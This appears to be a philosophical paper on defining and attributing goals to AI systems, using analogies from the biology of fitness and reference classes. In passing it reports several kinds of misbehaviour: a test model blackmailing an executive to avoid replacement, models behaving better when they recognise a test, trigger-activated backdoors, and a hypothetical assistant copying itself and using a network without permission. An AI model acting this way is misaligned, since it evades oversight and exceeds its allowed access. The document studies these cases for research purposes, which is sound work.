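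*Field goals* also describes a self-driving car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint. This example suggests a further difficulty, because the same signals reach every car on the road, but the cars are going to different places. The signals help explain how each car stays on course, but we have to mention the destination someone entered to explain why it is on that course.

Field theory suggests that we could limit the reference environment to settings that have the relevant field. A sunflower isn't bad at following the sun just because it can't do so in a dark cellar. This limit is reasonable if we specify the field in advance. If we decide that the field was missing whenever the system fails, we fall back into the triviality trap. For a language model, the field might include its instructions, although it is debatable whether a prompt belongs to the system or to its surroundings.

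### Settings that cannot separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for failures like the CoinRun agent's, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They found it in a second game, where agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes, there were more boxes than keys in training and fewer in testing.

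Suppose a training level has three keys and ten boxes. An agent that seeks open boxes and an agent that seeks keys should both collect all three keys. If a test level has ten keys and three boxes, the first agent needs only three keys, while the second will try to collect all ten. The agents in the experiment kept collecting keys they had no use for.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation, rather than a lack of skill, only if the system can still achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent either goal internally. The distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of skill matters in practice because making a system more competent normally helps it cope with new settings, but if it is planning for the wrong goal, greater competence may only make it better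 at reaching that goal.

The weights matter less for identifying a goal than for measuring how reliably a system achieves it. "Reach the right-hand end" fits the CoinRun agent better than "get the coin" as long as levels with a moved coin get some weight, so a researcher mainly needs a reference environment that includes such levels. In Brandon's terms, moving the coin makes a selective difference between the two descriptions, whereas a new background colour might make no difference to either. The weights would matter more for identifying the goal of an agent that went for the coin in some levels and the end in others.

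*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) traces goal misgeneralization either to training settings that aren't varied enough or to a proxy that correlates with the intended goal only in training. More varied training helped the CoinRun agent. But *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objected that the early experiments didn't show the problem in realistic settings, because the test settings were so different from the training ones.

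In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained large language models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. In one version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and its other bad behaviour also appeared only with the trigger. Whether or not this counts as a change of goal, an evaluator who didn't know about the trigger could have run thousands of tests without finding anything wrong.

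### When a model takes a situation for a test

A test is also an environment. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models often recognise when they are being tested, and some models behave differently when they do. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to try to avoid being replaced. The model did so much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

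This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test made the difference, since whatever led the model towards blackmail might also have led it to treat the situation as real. Anthropic obtained more direct evidence later that year, when its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model misbehaved somewhat more.

Suppose a model behaves well in 99 per cent of the situations it classifies as tests and 90 per cent of those it classifies as real. If it always recognises the evaluators' tests, they will see one failure in a hundred, while users may see one in ten. More tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the test failure rate more precise. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, evaluators need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or records of ordinary use.

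The difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show that such a model has the goal of deceiving its evaluators, because it might have learned to respond one way to contrived stories and another way to ordinary requests. On either explanation, anyone who measures the model's dispositions has to treat "looks like a test" as a relevant feature of the environment.

### Choosing the weights

Evaluators often set weights without discussing them. *Defining AI Agents* cites a survey that sorts tests of AI agents by environment, into code, the web, operating systems, mobile devices, science and games. A plain average of an agent's scores in these six categories would give games as much weight as code. Few companies would choose that weighting if they wanted an agent to write software.

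The best way to predict a system's ordinary performance is to weight each setting by how often the system will meet it. These weights are the closest equivalent to the proportions of trees in the moths' wood. But they depend on a forecast, and they give very little weight to rare settings where a failure might be disastrous.

Averaging over settings also assumes that each task takes place in just one of them. Abrams notes that when organisms pass through several environments for short periods, their chances of survival multiply. If a job takes the specialist through nine familiar settings and one unfamiliar one, its average success rate is 87.5 per cent. But if it has to succeed in all ten, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of finishing the job is 0.95⁹ × 0.2, or about 13 per cent.

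Another approach is to judge a system by its worst setting. The specialist then scores 20 per cent and the all-rounder 70. This suits safety tests, where someone may deliberately look for the setting in which a system fails. But every system fails in some setting. No robot, for example, can reach a charger through a locked steel door. The worst case is therefore informative only after someone has decided which settings to include, and that decision can be as hard to justify as a set of weights.

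Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more general answer in 2007, as part of a definition of machine intelligence. They considered every environment that a computer program could simulate and gave more weight to the simpler ones:

weight of an environment = 2^(−length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it)

Each extra bit in a setting's shortest description halves its weight. If these were the only two settings and the unfamiliar one took three more bits to describe, the familiar one would have eight times its weight, and the specialist would average 86.7 per cent. This rule needs no forecast, but no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. The length also depends on the programming language. In a language where the unfamiliar setting took three fewer bits to describe than the familiar one, the specialist would average only 28.3 per cent.

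The rule has an even more basic drawback for predicting what a system will do, which is that simple environments aren't necessarily common. An office is very hard to describe in full, but an AI agent is more likely to work in one than in an empty grid.

Researchers can also give a range instead of a single number. If they expect between 80 and 95 per cent of settings to be familiar, the specialist's average lies between 80 and 91.25 per cent.

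| Weighting | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar settings 0.9 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Familiar settings 0.5 | 57.5% | 70% |
| Worst case | 20% | 70% |
| Familiar settings 0.8 to 0.95 | 80% to 91.25% | 70% |

This seems the best practice for most purposes, as long as the researchers also publish the separate results of 95 and 20 per cent, so that people who expect different conditions can apply their own weights. A range can still be enough for a practical decision. The specialist has the higher average success at every weight between 0.8 and 0.95, so a company that accepts this range and cares about average success can choose the specialist without knowing the exact weight. If the range included two thirds, the company would first have to find out more about how often the system will encounter something unfamiliar.

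## Does the goal belong to the model, to a running copy or to a type of system?

The company choosing between the specialist and the all-rounder also has to decide what "the specialist" refers to. It could mean a trained neural network, that network with the company's instructions added, one copy working on one task, or a whole product with its tools and filters. These can have different success rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises for any individual that we can classify in more than one way.

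### One driver, four probabilities

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely Anna is to have a car accident this year. Anna is 20 and drives very little. Four per cent of all drivers have an accident in a year, but the rate is 9 per cent among 20-year-olds, 2 per cent among people who drive very little, and 5 per cent among 20-year-olds who drive very little. Anna belongs to all four groups, or reference classes. The insurer might prefer the narrowest, but can always narrow it further by adding her town, her car and her eyesight, until Anna is the only member and there are no useful records from which to estimate a rate.

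Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of this problem. People usually see it as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is just a frequency within some class. If a probability is instead a propensity, it belongs to a set-up that tends to produce some outcome, and "a 20-year-old at the wheel" is a different set-up from "an infrequent driver at the wheel". A theory could give Anna a propensity of her own, whatever group we put her in, but Hájek objects that such theories don't make clear why anyone should base a decision on the number.

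Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The insurer can ask for the probability of an accident given that a driver is 20, or given that a driver is 20 and drives very little. The four figures don't conflict, because each is conditional on different facts. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which figure the insurer should use for Anna.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem is less severe for predictions about many individuals at once, although statistics alone can't solve it for one individual. For instance, if two methods give an insurer very different estimates of accident risk for the same ten thousand drivers, the insurer can count the accidents after a year and correct whichever method did worse.

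### Which sparrow is fitter?

An organism lives only once, so biologists have to estimate its propensity to reproduce from other organisms that they class with it. In a hypothetical population, large sparrows leave 3.5 offspring on average and small ones 1.9, while early breeders leave 3.4 and late breeders 2. A large sparrow that breeds late is then fitter than a small one that breeds early if biologists class them by size, but less fit if they class them by breeding time. If they use both traits, large late breeders average 3 and small early breeders 2.8, so the large sparrow is slightly fitter again, though a third trait could reverse the order.

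Abrams argued in 2007 that this problem is worse for propensities than for frequencies, because a propensity is supposed to be a cause. The large sparrow can belong to several classes with different averages, but it can't have several tendencies of different strengths to do the same thing in the same situation. There might then be no fact about which sparrow is fitter. A defender of propensities could say that one description of the sparrow is privileged. Abrams thinks the only good candidate is the complete physical description, which, as we have seen, pushes nearly every propensity to 0 or 1.

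### Organisms or types

Philosophers of biology also disagree about what has fitness. They use "token" for a particular organism and "type" for a kind of organism, such as large sparrows.

In *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, Grant Ramsey argues that fitness belongs to tokens and that biologists sort organisms into types only for convenience. Many traits, such as height, vary continuously. We could divide heights into spans of 10 cm and call Darwin, who was 183 cm tall, "height type 19", but this only makes the measurement coarser. Selection can favour taller individuals without such divisions. Traits also work in combination. Aggression may harm a weak animal but help a strong one, so the type "aggressive" has no fixed effect on an animal's prospects. Ramsey concludes that an organism's fitness depends on its full set of traits and its environment, just as a glass's fragility depends on its shape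 and material as well as its thickness.

Abrams took the opposite view in 2009, arguing that types are what organisms inherit and what selection favours. A sparrow's offspring don't inherit its whole life. A trait can also spread without affecting every organism that has it. A scent that attracts mates doesn't help a moth that dies of parasites before mating, but selection can still favour the scent if it helps often enough.

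Abrams developed this position in a 2023 book, which Pence (2024) reviews in *Marshall Abrams's Evolution and the Machinery of Chance*. According to Pence, Abrams holds that the life of a single house sparrow is too sensitive to small details to support useful probabilities. A whole population in its environment is more stable, so Abrams applies the probabilities of evolution to that instead. Pence replies that Abrams needs a fuller theory of what a trait is, since traits have such a large causal role in this account. He also notices a tension in the book, because Abrams says that individual lives are too varied to support these probabilities but elsewhere allows repeated trials to differ considerably.

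Pence and Ramsey have argued that the fitness of organisms is fundamental and that other uses of the concept derive from it. Each side seems strongest on a different question. Ramsey is right that a sparrow's prospects depend on all its traits together, and averaging over large sparrows doesn't change them. But no other sparrow has exactly the same traits, so a biologist has to group it with others to estimate those prospects or to explain why large sparrows became common.

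### Candidates in an AI system

In an AI system, a disposition could belong to more things than it could in an organism. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes three. The model is the trained artefact, mainly its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and it stays the same until someone retrains it. The agent is the model as somebody has set it up, with a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation), a persona and permission to use certain tools. A workload is a single, short-lived running process. We can add a fourth, the whole product, which may include filters and several models.

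| Candidate | What stays fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The network | Prompts, personas, tools, users |
| Weights with a prompt or persona | The network and its standing instructions | Users and their requests |
| One running copy | The conversation so far | What happens next |
| Whole product | Models, instructions, tools and filters | Users and the outside world |

Philosophers have compared most of these candidates while asking which of them, if any, has a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments. One objection to the model is that its behavior varies too much between conversations to fit a single set of beliefs and desires. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What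 We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore identifies our conversation partner with a virtual entity bound to the memory of a particular conversation.

Chalmers's view allows this entity to survive if a company switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. In one of their examples, Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not that internal state, and might end the line on "habit" instead. The very small goal of ending on "rabbit" therefore belongs to a running copy of a particular model.

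A dispositional definition of goals doesn't have to apply only to the model, only to a running copy or only to a type of system. Like Kroll's processor without its fans, a model can have a disposition that the filtered product lacks. A copy that is booking flights can also have a goal that the model doesn't have in general.

We have to choose between the model, the running copy and the type of system if we want to act on the answer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and consults other companies' models. The home ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The copies might all share one goal, or some might have conflicting goals. The law could deter such behaviour only by directing a penalty at whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues propose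 legal companies that people would own and AIs would run. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since the rest might waste the company's money. This would create clear bearers of goals, whereas the philosophical arguments are about which existing things have goals.

### How much prompts and personas change

Whether the goal belongs to the weights alone or to the weights with a persona would hardly matter if personas affected only style. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which that was nearly the case. It compared characters that differed only in their persona descriptions. Tone and humour varied sharply, but the core of the advice was much the same. Personas did affect how complete the factual answers were, because they influenced which facts a character included.

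Prompts made a much larger difference in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which tested models that extra training had led to identify as Hitler some of the time. They did so in 31 per cent of cases with no system prompt, 69 per cent with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and zero with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". On a separate set of questions, the models gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time without a system prompt and between 3 and 19 per cent of the time with various prompts, in no clear pattern. Because these models had unusual training, the results don't establish how much an ordinary model varies, but they do show that a figure for "the model" can mislead badly if it is reported without the prompt.

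Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used this variation by writing system prompts at seven levels, from "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty and avoiding risk" through neutral to an equally absolute preference for risk. In effect, they treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate thing to measure.

Models' internal states also provide evidence. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal states across characters. Out of thousands of dimensions, four accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between characters in one model, eight in another and nineteen in the third. Gilg and colleagues found an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a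 phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the signal became strong for phishing.

This suggests that at least some preferences belong to the model with a persona rather than to the weights alone. Whether a persona could have a mind is a separate question. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's view that such characters are only projections by the user, and instead locate them in the workspace of the conversation. But even if Birch is right, a persona can still affect what the system would do, which is all a dispositional definition requires.

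### Running the same copy again

Sober's example of identical twins is about as close as biology comes to running the same organism twice, but twins give only two results, and their surroundings differ slightly. AI researchers can save a model's weights and a conversation, then continue from the same point a thousand times.

Rerunning each conversation many times can show whether the risk of harm is spread across conversations or concentrated in a few, which an average rate does not show. Suppose 100 conversations produce one harmful act. Each may have had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, or one may have been certain to go wrong while the other 99 were safe. If researchers rerun every conversation a thousand times, they will see about ten harmful acts in each conversation in the first case, and a thousand, all from the same conversation, in the second.

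Ramsey's and Abrams's views also differ less when applied to exact copies, although neither was writing about AI. Large sparrows share one trait but differ in many others, whereas copies with the same weights, text and settings share everything about the system that affects what it will do next. The type therefore has the same propensities as each copy, but only until the copies' conversations diverge.

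Even then, researchers have to decide what to hold fixed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a program then usually picks one at random using these probabilities. If researchers also fix the random choices, the copy will do almost the same thing every time, and the probability of harm will be close to 0 or 1. Abrams reached the same result for organisms by specifying every physical detail. Researchers therefore have to leave the random choices out of the description to get an informative propensity.

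Rerunning a copy also doesn't restore its surroundings. A website may have changed, or someone may have replied to an email that the first copy sent. A thousand reruns of one conversation give a precise rate for that conversation, but not for the next user's conversation, which will be different. Researchers still have to choose a class of conversations, much as the insurer had to choose a class of drivers.

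### One in 9,900 and 30 in 100

Suppose a safety test consists of 10,000 runs. In 9,900 of them, the system receives ordinary requests and commits one harmful act in total. In the other 100, it receives an extreme instruction, such as to achieve its aim at any cost, and commits 30 harmful acts.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it cause harm in ordinary use? | 1 ÷ 9,900 | 0.01% |
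| How often does it cause harm under the extreme instruction? | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| How often would it cause harm if one run in 100 had that instruction? | 31 ÷ 10,000 | 0.31% |

A business with ordinary customers needs the first figure. Someone who worries about a malicious user needs the second, since that user will choose the instruction that works. The pooled figure of 0.31 per cent includes every run, but it depends on the testers' decision to use the extreme instruction in 1 per cent of them. If they had used it in one run in a thousand, the pooled rate would be about 0.04 per cent, and if they had used it in one in ten, about 3 per cent. So the pooled rate predicts the rate in actual use only if the test had the same mixture of instructions as actual use.

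The first two figures also differ in how well the test supports them. One harmful act in 9,900 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.06 per cent or one far below 0.001 per cent. The rate under the extreme instruction is probably between 21 and 40 per cent. Either group can be divided further. If the one harmful act came from the 200 ordinary runs that involved payments, the observed rate for payments is 0.5 per cent, although one case is weak evidence.

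In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how likely it is to manifest in given conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions it manifests in. A dog that always sits for its owner and never for anyone else has a strong disposition to sit on command, but not a robust one. The system in the test has a fairly strong disposition to cause harm under the extreme instruction, and little sign of one in ordinary use. Kasirzadeh and McGeer add that we may call a dog aggressive, as a precaution, even if it only occasionally attacks. People may reasonably call the system dangerous for the same reason, as long as they also state the conditions.

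The instruction may have supplied the harmful goal, so we cannot infer from the 30 per cent that the weights have one.

### Where the system ends

That diagnosis treats the instruction as something outside the model. One reason to do so is that people can change a prompt in seconds without changing the weights. If every new prompt created a new system, a developer could release a model that one sentence turns into a criminal's assistant, then claim that somebody else created the dangerous system. *AI Identity* also points out that an attacker can insert instructions into a system prompt, or misuse an agent's tools, while the underlying model stays the same. We would normally say that someone had attacked the agent, not that a different agent had replaced it.

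On the other hand, some prompts seem as much a part of the system as its weights. A company's system prompt may stay in place through millions of conversations. The simulated character that planned a Valentine's Day party had that aim only because somebody wrote it into the character's description. Arbel and colleagues count system prompts, user prompts, accumulated memories and several stages of training among the sources of an AI's goals. The weights also do nothing until they receive input, so any tendency we ascribe to them is a tendency under some range of inputs.

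If we follow Hájek and treat probabilities as conditional, the basic figures don't depend on where we draw the system's boundary. The probability of harm given these weights and this instruction is 30 per cent wherever we draw it. The boundary matters when we calculate an average, because we then hold the system fixed and vary its surroundings.

It therefore makes sense to count as part of the system whatever will stay fixed in the use we are asking about. For a bank that runs a customer service agent, the system prompt is part of the system and the customers' messages are part of its surroundings. For a developer who publishes weights that anyone can download, every prompt is part of the surroundings. The bank and the developer may then report very different rates of harm for the same weights, and both can be right. An agent's stored notes start out as part of the surroundings, because they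 record what happened there, but they become part of the system if the agent carries them into every later task.

This rule doesn't always let us attribute a goal to one component. Suppose researchers test two models, each with the same two system prompts, and count how often each combination pursues some unwanted outcome.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | 1% |
| Model Y | 2% | 1% |

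The outcome is common only when model X has prompt P. Changing either one makes the behaviour almost disappear, so someone who varied only the prompt would blame the prompt, and someone who varied only the model would blame the model. The 40 per cent cannot sensibly be divided between them, since neither produces much of it without the other. If anything here has the goal, it is model X with prompt P. The developer of X and the writer of P can each prevent the behaviour by changing their own part.

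## Do goals cause behaviour or only summarise it?

If the writer of prompt P changes one sentence and the unwanted outcome almost disappears, the sentence clearly affected what the system did, but it is less clear that a goal did. "Model X with prompt P pursues this outcome 40 per cent of the time" might describe a state of the system that produces the behaviour, or it might only report how often the behaviour occurs. A rate can't cause the runs it was calculated from. Philosophers of biology have disagreed about the same question about fitness for more than twenty years. Causalists hold that fitness is a cause of evolutionary change, while statisticalists hold that it only summarises such change.

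### Fitness as a summary

Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, distinguished two things that biologists call fitness. Vernacular fitness is an organism's overall competitive advantage from traits such as sharp eyesight. Predictive fitness, which appears in the equations of population genetics, is the expected rate at which a gene or trait will increase relative to others. They denied that predictive fitness is a cause and compared it to the expected return on an investment, which is only an estimate of the future growth that profits and dividends will cause.

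They also attacked the view, which Sober had made popular in 1984, that selection and drift act on a population as gravity and air resistance act on a falling ball. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin four times. The probability of exactly two heads is 6 in 16, and the probability of four heads is 1 in 16. If four heads come up, we don't need an extra cause called chance to explain it, because the same coin, tossed in the same way, can produce either result. Likewise, if the less fit of two types takes over a population by luck, we don't need to suppose that a force of drift overcame the force of selection. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, also denied that selection and drift are forces, and argued that explanations by selection and by drift both appeal to the statistical structure of a population.

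The fullest statement of the view came later, in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, 2017), which compares natural selection with the movement of a centre of mass. Two particles fly apart inside a container while their centre of mass stays still. When one hits the wall and bounces back, the centre of mass starts to move at once. No signal reaches it and nothing pushes it, because its position follows from the positions of the particles. In the same way, the frequencies of traits follow from organisms being born, breeding and dying. On this view, once we have listed every birth and death, there is nothing left for selection to cause.

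Walsh and colleagues allow that large-scale properties can be causes. Air pressure can burst a balloon, although pressure is only the combined effect of many molecules. But the molecules' collisions cause the burst, whereas births and deaths add up to a change in frequencies rather than causing it.

Walsh and colleagues' argument from population size concerns how fast a trait spreads. Gillespie showed that a type with a steady number of offspring increases its share of the population when it competes with a more variable type that has the same average, and that the increase is larger in a small population than in a large one. So how fast a trait spreads can depend on the total number of organisms, including those that lack the trait. Since that total isn't a property of any organism with the trait, the number that predicts the trait's spread can't just be the average of its bearers' propensities.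 Walsh and colleagues conclude that trait fitness is a primitive concept, which biologists can't define by the properties of individual organisms.

They support this with an analogy about samples. Two coins may both land heads five times in ten even though one is fair and the other biased. In the same way, they argue, two populations might match in all their individual causes and still differ in trait fitness. The analogy is weak because the results of ten tosses are outcomes, not causes. Two coins of exactly the same shape and weight, tossed in the same way, would have the same bias.

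They also hold that whether a population is undergoing selection depends on the model a biologist chooses. In their example, a population starts with ten organisms of type H and ten of type T, all of which breed once and then die. In a warm year each H leaves six offspring and each T leaves four, and in a cool year the numbers are reversed. Six of the next eight years are warm, and H rises from 50 to 84 per cent of the population.

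One biologist can say that H was fitter and that selection favoured it, since H averaged 5.5 offspring over those years and T averaged 4.5. Another can say that the types were equally fit, because warm and cool years are equally common in the long run, and that H was lucky. If each year has an even chance of being warm, six or more warm years in eight will occur about 14 per cent of the time. Walsh and colleagues think both descriptions are correct, which they argue would be impossible if selection were a cause that had either acted on the population or not.

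A causalist can reply that the two biologists are using different reference environments. H is fitter than T in a climate where three years in four are warm, and the two are equally fit in a climate where half the years are warm. These statements are compatible, and the facts are objective once the biologist has chosen what to study, as Abrams held about selection in general.

### A tumbler and its shards

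The causalist reply about population size comes from Ramsey, in *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*. We could measure a tumbler's fragility by the number of shards we expect from it over ten years, which depends on its shape, its thickness and how people use it. If the glass is a very rare shade of chartreuse and breaks into 50 pieces, the number of shards of that shade in the world doubles if there were 50 before, but doesn't noticeably change if there were a million. The number of other shards greatly affects how much the tumbler changes how common such shards are, but it doesn't affect how fragile the tumbler is, so we wouldn't conclude that fragility is only a statistic.

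Ramsey's distinction between a type's share of the population and its growth applies here too. He accuses Walsh and colleagues of switching from share to growth when they write that the "rate of growth of a trait type" depends on factors such as population size.

Being rare can still be a real advantage. Birds that hunt salamanders get better at spotting the colour patterns they have met most often, so a salamander with an uncommon pattern is more likely to escape. The frequency of a pattern affects what the birds learn, which affects how many salamanders survive. Nothing similar connects a tumbler in one kitchen with broken glass in another. When a pasture can feed only a fixed number of cows, the size of the herd affects each calf's prospects because the other cows eat the grass, which is also an ordinary cause.

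The tumbler is a good defence of the propensities of individual organisms, but Walsh and colleagues had already accepted these. They describe vernacular fitness as a causal propensity and say that their thesis concerns only models of how traits change in frequency. The two sides therefore disagree less than it appears from their labels, though they still disagree about whether a difference in fitness between traits is itself a cause of the change in their frequency.

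### Between the two camps

Sober took a middle position in 2013, arguing that the fitness of a trait isn't a propensity but that variation in fitness is. A trait's fitness, as far as survival is concerned, is the probability that an organism survives given that it has the trait. Suppose that the dark moths in a wood are exactly the long-tongued ones, and that each of them has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the season. Both traits then have a fitness of 0.6, even if the colour protects the moths and the tongue is useless, so we can't learn from their fitness which trait helps. To find out, a biologist would have to change one without the other, for instance by painting some of the dark moths pale.

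Sober thinks variation in fitness is different, because it makes a population likely to change. Walsh and colleagues reject this. But suppose someone painted all the tree trunks so that birds could see dark and pale moths equally well. The difference in fitness would disappear, and dark moths would stop spreading except by luck. Walsh and colleagues could answer that the paint worked only by changing what happened to individual moths. That is true, but the pressure in a balloon is a cause even though it works only through individual molecules. The moths' chances of survival at the start of the season also don't add up to the result, as births and deaths do, because the same chances could have led to a different result.

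Sober also has a practical reason for preferring traits to individuals. In his article on the twins, he compares the life of one organism to a single coin toss, and we can learn very little from one toss about the coin's bias. But if we toss a thousand different coins once each, the proportion of heads gives a good estimate of their average bias.

Drouet and Merlin (2014), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness and the Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, doubt that fitness is a propensity in the sense used by philosophers of probability. They find two incompatible accounts in Mills and Beatty's article. The first compares fitness to solubility. The environment triggers an organism's fitness, as water triggers salt's solubility, unless something such as a forest fire interferes. Salt practically always dissolves in water, so on this account fitness involves no chance. On the second,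 fitness is an organism's whole range of chances of leaving no offspring, one, two and so on, which would make it a set of propensities instead of a single one.

Drouet and Merlin then ask what a difference in fitness can explain. In their example, one organism is equally likely to leave three or five offspring, and leaves three. Another has a probability of 0.6 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving three and 0.1 of leaving five, and leaves five. The first is fitter, with an expected four offspring to the second's two, but it leaves fewer. Even if each organism's own propensities explain how many offspring it left, the difference in fitness doesn't explain why the second left more than the first.

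This is right about a single pair, in which the less fit organism leaves more offspring than the fitter one 5 per cent of the time. But among a thousand organisms of each kind, the difference in fitness would explain why the fitter kind left more offspring. Similarly, an AI agent's stronger tendency to finish its tasks may explain why it finished more of them than a worse agent over a thousand runs, but not why it failed on a particular run when the worse agent succeeded.

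Suárez thinks both camps are partly right, because people use "fitness" for an organism's dispositions, for its chances and for the observed frequencies. The dispositions cause the frequencies. They ground the chances rather than cause them, much as a coin's symmetry makes it fair without causing it to be fair. The probabilities in a biologist's model represent the chances, and Suárez agrees with the statisticalists that these have no causal powers.

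Mayne replies that the propensity view requires physical things, such as organisms and their surroundings, to cause reproductive outcomes, but never implied that dispositions cause probabilities. Mayne relies on an account of causation in terms of intervention. Changing the physical properties on which an organism's fitness depends would also change its chances of leaving various numbers of offspring, and on this account that is enough to make fitness a causal notion. Researchers can apply the same test to an AI system, which they can alter much more precisely than a moth.

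### The same dispute about goals

The closest counterpart of statisticalism in the debate about goals is Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent. As Rajcic and Søgaard present it, a goal is whatever predicts well, so two observers can ascribe different goals to the same system and both be correct, provided that each predicts successfully in their own context. Walsh and colleagues say something very similar about the two biologists and the weather.

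Dennett argued in 1991 that the predictions we make by ascribing goals pick out real patterns in behaviour, and that someone who couldn't see these patterns would be missing something about the world. But a pattern in behaviour can be real without causing the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast Dennett's view with an approach they trace to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting is a cause of the action. On this view, if someone goes to the fridge because she wants milk, her wanting milk helps cause her to go.

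Researchers in AI safety have divided along similar lines. Shimi argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is a property of a system's behaviour and not of its structure. This view is appealing if the concern is safety, because two systems that would act alike in every situation are equally dangerous. Richard Ngo, that same year, wanted a definition that also covers a system's internal workings, such as whether it plans ahead. He thought of a system's goals as built from its own concepts.

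These views conflict less if "goal", like "fitness", has two senses. In one sense, a goal is a summary of behaviour. When researchers calculate how well "it wants the cheese" predicts a mouse's moves, the result doesn't cause the moves, just as a centre of mass doesn't move its particles. In the other sense, a goal is a state that exists before the mouse moves and would have sent it elsewhere had the state been different, so it is a cause in the ordinary sense. A behavioural definition can measure the pattern well without settling whether such a state explains it. The same pattern can have different causes, as with the two robots that always reached the charger, one by pursuing what it wanted and the other by bungling its escape.

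Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers will find such states, partly because different mechanisms can lead to the same goal, both across systems and within one. A detector that works for the pursuit of cheese in one network may fail in the next. Rosenberg had raised a similar objection about the cockroach and the zebra, and a similar answer applies here, that the mechanism may vary from case to case and still cause the behaviour in each.

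They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether or not she knows it. These cases make it harder to say what a goal is about, but they don't show that the internal state has no effect on behaviour. If someone altered the state that makes the mouse look for yellow things, the mouse would stop finding cheese.

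Their evidence from neuroscience is more of a challenge. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice represented how far they had got through a task, and interpret this as showing that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If AI systems work like this, researchers who look for a stored representation of the goal could find none in a system that reliably pursues one. It might be better to look for whatever keeps the system moving towards the goal.

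### Reading goals from internal states

Researchers have tried to detect goals inside AI systems by training classifiers, often called probes, to read some fact from a model's internal workings. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with a behavioural definition. They compared policies chosen at random with policies that are nearly the best for some reward, and measured a policy's goal-directedness by the odds that it belongs to the second group:

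goal-directedness = p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the policy was produced by pursuing a reward. A policy with p = 0.8 therefore scores 4.

They tested this on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four possible actions. They solved half of the problems and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue for telling reward-seeking policies from random ones was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it visited. Reward-seeking policies tended to stay put less and visit more states. That fits the worry that goal-directed systems keep their options open, but a system whose goal was to stay still would probably get a low score for goal-directedness.

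For language models, Xu and Rivera used internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. They further trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from one randomly chosen token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. On models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier ranked those that had learned from one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those that had learned from ten tokens and then those that had learned from every token.

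The style of training affects the activations in a way that carries over to new material. It is much less clear that this effect has to do with goals. Xu and Rivera intended learning from one token to resemble learning from a rare reward, which should favour systems that look far ahead. But a model that learns to predict one random token in a sum isn't working towards a distant outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a meaningful test, both a simple and a more complex classifier did no better than chance. They concluded that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, but acknowledged that their choice of classifier may explain the result.

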